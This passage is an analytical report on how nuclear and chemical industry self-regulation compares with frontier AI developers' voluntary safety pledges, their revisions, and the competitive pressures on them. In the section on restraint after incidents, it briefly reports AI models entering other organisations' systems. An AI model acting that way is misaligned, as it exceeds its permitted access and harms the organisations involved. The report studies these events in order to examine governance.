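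INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, who ran a company with dozens of power plants, told a reporter that he always knew what was going on at its nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

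Nuclear companies faced financial pressure as well as pressure from other executives. They insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer could see INPO's grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover, and none had ever left.

INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, but it was not satisfied with the owner's response. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned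 it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

Industry officials usually credit INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. The Peach Bottom case suggests that this was not always enough, because private pressure failed there for a long time before the regulator used a power that INPO did not have.

### How much INPO improved safety

A year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 they had been running more than 90% of the time for three years. Emergency shutdowns also became much less common, and the United States has had no comparable accident since.

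It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every company with a reactor joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which may encourage frank discussion but prevents outsiders from checking its judgements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

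Still, the case for INPO is stronger than for Responsible Care. Rees documented changes in how companies ran their plants, and Peach Bottom shows that a bad assessment could have serious consequences. Ho Nieh, the current head of the NRC, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

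INPO's members also had a strong financial reason to follow its advice. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In both industries, the best evidence of improvement concerns precautions that also saved companies money, so neither programme shows that competitors will keep a costly promise that brings them no return.

### Which lessons apply to AI

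*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the scale of a possible disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers who study domestic AI safety rules are generally optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power. But the two industries differ in ways that matter for a voluntary programme.

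| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 | 26 in 2010 | 12 with published safety frameworks |
| Checks | Each company assessed itself | Inspectors, including staff of other operators | Mostly the companies themselves, with some outside evaluators |
| Competition | Direct | Limited when INPO began | Direct |
| Consequences of poor performance | Pressure from other members | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums and possible shutdown | Bad publicity, and fines for some legal breaches |

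The small number of frontier AI companies is an advantage for voluntary safety commitments. A dozen chief executives can meet in person, and each would notice if another stopped cooperating.

Competition is the most important difference. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regulated monopolies in their own areas, so a company could lend engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers to it. AI developers sell to the same customers and may be only months apart in capability. If Google sent engineers to inspect OpenAI, they would learn things that could help Google catch up. Embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem because they do not work for a rival.

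The oil commission expected similar trouble among oil companies. It warned that they might refuse to reveal proprietary technology to each other's inspectors, and would want assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. It still recommended a safety institute, but one adapted to companies that compete and use many different technologies.

Nuclear power, the industry that invented this model, now has more competition of its own, and newcomers do not automatically accept the model. Dozens of companies, many of them start-ups, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others may join later, and most have never built a reactor. But in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive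 acknowledged that developers want to protect their designs, and said INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them.

AI companies are also less clearly hostages of each other. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that they are, because one company's catastrophe could turn the public and governments against all of them. This is plausible for a very large disaster, but after a smaller one customers could move to a competitor, which a household served by a local electricity monopoly could not do. An AI company might then gain from a rival's accident and would have less reason to help prevent it.

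Trout also points out that a shared risk does not guarantee cooperation. From 1975, American law required every reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but the operators had no effective system for policing each other until after Three Mile Island. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' safety association, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

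Trout proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect its members and set minimum precautions, and a company that refused could not simply leave. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. Insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, but the proposal would provide a sanction that Responsible Care lacked.

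A mutual insurer would still need the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", an agency that could punish a company when its peers could not. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so no agency can shut them down as the nuclear regulator shut down Peach Bottom. A successful voluntary programme can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Nieh has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections.

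## Why some pledges hold when a rival pulls ahead

The chemical and nuclear programmes worked best where a precaution also saved companies money. The table compares the main pledges by AI companies, which differ widely in how much they demand of the company and in who can check that it keeps them. "Position" is a rough judgement of whether the company was ahead of or behind its rivals when it had to act on the pledge.

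| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Who can check | Who can release the company | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing and assist a rival (2018) | Very high | OpenAI | OpenAI, though it must keep the charter online | Near the front | Not clearly triggered; possibly rewritten without notice |
| 16 companies: White House commitments (2023) | Mostly low | Outsiders, from published documents | Each company, in practice | Mixed | Partly kept; some quiet non-fulfilment |
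| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment (2023) | High | OpenAI | OpenAI | Near the front | Quiet non-fulfilment, then rewriting |
| Anthropic: safeguards against biological misuse (2023) | Moderate | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Near the front | Kept, after rewriting part of the security standard |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are missing (2023) | Very high | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Near the front | Rewriting, before any pause fell due |
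| 20 companies: publish a safety framework (2024) | Low | Anyone | Each company, in practice | Mixed | 12 kept it; quiet non-fulfilment by 8 |
| Google: explain outside testing (2024) | Low | Anyone | Google | Claimed to lead | Narrow reading and quiet non-fulfilment, partly corrected |
| xAI: thresholds in its draft framework (2025) | Moderate | Outsiders, in part | xAI | Catching up | Rewriting |
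| OpenAI: safeguards for High capability (2025) | Moderate | OpenAI, and lately some outside assessors | OpenAI | Near the front | Disputed narrow reading; escape clause unused |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: admit embedded evaluators (2026) | Moderate | The evaluators | Each company | Near the front | Anthropic kept it; OpenAI has so far given less access than it promised |
| OpenAI: no restart without new safeguards (September 2026) | Four weeks of training | OpenAI | OpenAI | Near the front | Kept, by its own judgement |
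| Anthropic: delay training its next model (November 2026) | At least six weeks | Anthropic and its evaluators | Anthropic | Near the front | Delay still running |

In practice, every company can release itself from its pledges, so that ability can't explain why some pledges lasted longer than others. The burden of keeping a pledge varies much more. No company that was clearly far behind has had to decide whether to keep a burdensome pledge. xAI comes closest, but it never said that it changed its thresholds to catch up.

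### Behind, level or ahead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on what the cases leave out. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers competed in a simplified race. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

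The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In their fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after the opponent had just made one. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This second result was barely significant, and it was not significant when they left out players' first-round choices.

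The experiment therefore suggests that a rival's carelessness matters more reliably than a rival's lead. OpenAI's rival clause is similar, since a competitor's weak safeguards can trigger it even if OpenAI is ahead. But the volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company's decision can harm people outside the race, and its managers answer to boards, investors and courts.

Companies' revisions of their safety frameworks don't follow their position in the race closely either. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. These are four of the larger revisions:

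| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were near the front and loosened far more commitments than they tightened. Meta, further back, tightened slightly more than it loosened and added many new ones. But these counts weight a promise to pause the same as a detail about reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta was among the companies that had weakened a pledge to pause, so a company can add dozens of commitments while loosening one of the hardest to keep.

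Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The share falls to 48% if every new commitment counts as a strengthening, but new commitments may be less demanding than the ones a company dropped.

### Reputation and the race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. By a "race to the top" he means showing that a precaution is practical and then using the market to make rivals adopt it, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring, where a company that loses recruits to a rival over a safety practice has a reason to copy it. He says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

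He acknowledges that this works better for the leading company but thinks it still works to some extent for others. This may be because rivals worry more about losing people to the leader than to a company in fifth place. If so, a company loses influence over its rivals' standards as it falls behind, which may also be when it is most tempted to lower its own.

The embedded evaluators fit this account best, because OpenAI promised to match an Anthropic precaution that no law required. But nobody has shown that recruits or customers led OpenAI to make the promise, and the company was also under pressure over the attack on Hugging Face.

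Anthropic's promise to pause, its best-known commitment, fits this pattern worst. In the discussion below Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. If he is right, fewer people may have been ready to penalise Anthropic than the angry reaction suggested.

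Anthropic also kept its standing relative to its rivals. Five months after Anthropic dropped the promise, the Future of Life Institute again gave it the highest overall grade of any company. The grade was a C-plus, the same as the previous winter, although the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Recruits and customers can only choose among existing companies, so a company can break its word and still be their most careful option. Reputation therefore gives a company more reason to stay ahead of its rivals on safety than to keep any particular promise.

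### Trust between rivals

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote in 2019, explain restraint by what each company expects the others to do. In their model, a company keeps a safeguard if it expects to earn more by keeping it than by dropping it. In the earlier example of two developers, dropping the safeguard always paid more, so no amount of trust would have helped. Suppose instead that customers have more confidence in AI when both developers keep the safeguard, so that each then earns 16 instead of 10. The other figures stay the same. If *t* is the probability that the rival keeps the safeguard, a developer should keep it too when

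16*t* + 4(1 − *t*) > 14*t* + 6(1 − *t*).

This is true if *t* is above one half. The developer now has a reason to cooperate, but only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Askell and colleagues identify four changes in incentives that make cooperation easier. In this example, any one of them would lower the trust needed from 50% to 33%:

- **Larger shared gains:** each developer earns 18 instead of 16 if both keep the safeguard.
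- **Lower exposure:** a developer that keeps it alone earns 5 instead of 4.
- **Less advantage from defecting:** a developer that drops it alone earns 12 instead of 14.
- **Larger shared losses:** each earns 5 instead of 6 if both drop it.

A close race makes a pledge harder to keep, because a small gain in speed can then decide who leads. If a developer could earn 15 instead of 14 by dropping the safeguard alone, it would need to be more than 67% confident that its rival would keep the safeguard. Askell and colleagues add that a company that shows it trusts another gives the other a reason to trust it in return. Distrust can spread in the same way.

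They think companies that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate more easily than this one-off example implies, because they can build trust and retaliate against a defector. But if AI advances very quickly, companies may get few chances to do either. They also warn that real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, or defect without intending to.

Watermarking is the best case for this explanation, because a common standard gave each company less to lose by acting first.

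Askell and colleagues model companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this is true, so their model can leave out decisions that managers make out of fear or because they think they are right. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits the model worst, because the company stopped without any assurance that a rival would do the same.

### Promises that cost little

A more sceptical explanation is that companies keep promises that require little of them and drop the rest. The Midas Project comes closest to arguing this in Model Republic, where it describes a pattern of companies setting aside promises that would interfere with a release. The group looks for broken promises, so it is more likely to notice a pledge that a company broke than one that quietly delayed a product.

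The frameworks give the sceptics some support. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all 12 companies described safeguards for released models and provided for updating their policies, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Companies were therefore more willing to reserve the right to change a policy than to state when they would stop.

The White House commitment to report what a model can do held best. All 16 companies met it, and these reports also serve as advertising. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework held worst. Eight of the 20 signatories did not publish one, though writing one takes little work for a large company. Evidently, being easy to keep isn't enough to make a promise hold when a company loses nothing by ignoring it.

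A pledge can also lead a company to make its safeguards less burdensome. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized better classifiers largely because Anthropic's policy pressed them to stop people getting round its safeguards. He believes the company would not otherwise have achieved that level of protection. He is defending a policy he worked on, but if he is right, the safeguards were practical partly because Anthropic had promised them, and it would be misleading to say that the company merely did what it would have done anyway.

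A pledge that is expensive to keep can also affect how a company judges its own models. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because that would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a company might technically keep its promise by never finding that the conditions for a pause were met.

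### Enforcement from outside

Many critics of voluntary pledges think that companies keep them only if someone else can force them to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

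OpenAI's charter is the best example of a pledge that has held, though a modest one. The company's agreement with California's Attorney General may have kept the charter's stop-and-assist clause online without making OpenAI any more likely to follow it.

The evidence from California's SB 53, which requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, fits less well. Zhu measured the share of changes that companies' own accounts of a revision either left out or mentioned only by general type. Among revisions for which companies had published an account, the share was 60% in the three from before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. There are too few revisions to show that the law made the accounts worse, but there is no sign that they improved.

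One reason may be that the law requires companies to explain why a framework changed but not to list what changed. A company can truthfully explain its general approach and leave readers to find dozens of altered commitments. Anthropic went further by adding a list of changes to its legal framework, but it removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts it, so readers can't check the list against the earlier texts.

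Enforcement also depends on someone reporting a breach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that most of the frontier AI rules it compared protect whistleblowers, but the Seoul commitments do not. An employee who knew that a signatory had ignored its own threshold would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

The United States government can act much more forcefully than California has under SB 53. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive within days of the model's public release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. These actions showed that the government could interrupt a release even in a close race, though it was not enforcing either company's pledge. Because such an order removes the company's choice, it is little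 evidence of whether the company would have kept its own pledge.

### Restraint after an incident

Another possibility is that companies slow down because something has frightened them, whatever they promised beforehand. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while facing the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both. They keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities from each other. An incident could therefore slow a race by convincing managers that the risk is higher than they had thought.

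OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation best. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for slowing or pausing in principle, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify. None had promised to go first. OpenAI then paused some training on its own after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September, which was much more than it had been willing to promise.

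Because the incidents were public, however, OpenAI may have been responding to the danger, the prospect of regulation, or both. The response to a similar incident that stayed secret would distinguish these motives, but the public would probably never hear about it.

Anthropic fits much less well. It reported that its own models had entered other organisations' systems in four cases, but it is not known to have paused over them. It delayed its next model in November, but Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. An earlier incident at OpenAI had influenced his thinking about the pace of AI, so the delay may have been a late response to a rival's accident. Even so, the company with the most serious incident stopped first, while its competitors carried on.

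### When competition is the stated reason

Anthropic itself provided evidence that competition mattered in one major change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This matches the collective action argument in Anthropic's policy.

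This is good evidence that Anthropic took competition into account, but not that a rival had pulled ahead, because the company was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen. A company that wants to loosen a rule also has a reason to blame competitors, so even a direct statement that competition was the cause needs some caution.

Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. But he also argued that careful companies should not slow down alone when others will not. The two reasons are compatible, because a pledge written on the assumption that rivals will cooperate may be badly designed if they don't.

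The evidence that competition led OpenAI to shorten its safety tests is less direct, because it comes from people interviewed by the Financial Times, not from the company. OpenAI's rival clause is direct evidence that the company wanted to be free to respond to competitors, but not that it has done so. Competition is only an inference for xAI's rewritten thresholds and Google's late safety report, since neither company gave it as a reason.

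### What timing can and cannot show

Much of the suspicion about the companies' motives comes from the timing of their changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching a model that had to meet it, and xAI dropped thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded some of them. Each change affected the model itself, so it is more suspicious than a revision that only happened near a launch.

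A coincidence with a rival's launch is much weaker evidence. Suppose that five rivals each release a model every eight weeks, at unrelated times. The chance that at least one of them releases a model in the eight days after any given date is about 54%. So more than half of framework revisions would come in the eight days before a rival's launch even if every company ignored its rivals.

A company can also publish a change long after deciding on it. Karnofsky had been arguing for Anthropic's change for about a year, so rivals' actions in February 2026 are unlikely to have been the original cause, though they could have affected when the company finished the work. Drafts, internal messages and testimony would be better evidence of motive than timing, but outsiders rarely see them.

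Companies may fail to report weakened commitments clearly without meaning to hide them. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. This pattern would make sense if companies preferred to draw attention to good news, but Zhu declines to infer intent, because the people who write these accounts may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on.

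The percentages are also less certain than they look, because Claude models did much of the initial sorting and all of the repeat checks, and no second person sorted the changes independently. The models' labels often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They were much more consistent in showing that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings.

### Few cases, seldom at full cost

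Anthropic or OpenAI is involved in 10 of the table's 12 rows. The rows are not independent, because the companies copy each other's policies and respond to the same governments and incidents. Most of the explanations also overlap. For example, when Anthropic adopted its safeguards against biological misuse, the cost was reasonable, its reputation was at stake and lawmakers were considering new rules. It is impossible to tell from one success which of these mattered most.

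Companies have also rarely had to accept the full consequences of keeping a promise. OpenAI has not had to give up its lead to a rival, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before it had to stop. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and both companies could keep selling their existing models. Karnofsky wrote that he had never counted on a substantial voluntary pause, although he thought a few developers might manage some slowdown if they were far ahead. None of these cases shows what a company would do if keeping a promise meant falling a year behind.

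Some restraint never becomes public, because a company that postpones a model under its safety framework may not want to help competitors or alarm customers by disclosing the delay. A company's failure to publish something it promised is much easier to find. This makes the public record look worse than companies' actual conduct, though secret breaches would have the opposite effect.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between companies. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, found less visible evidence of conflict over AI governance at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. Microsoft may have had fewer disputes, or its staff may have kept them private. OpenAI has not disclosed whether a rival was ahead when its safety committee twice asked it to delay a model.
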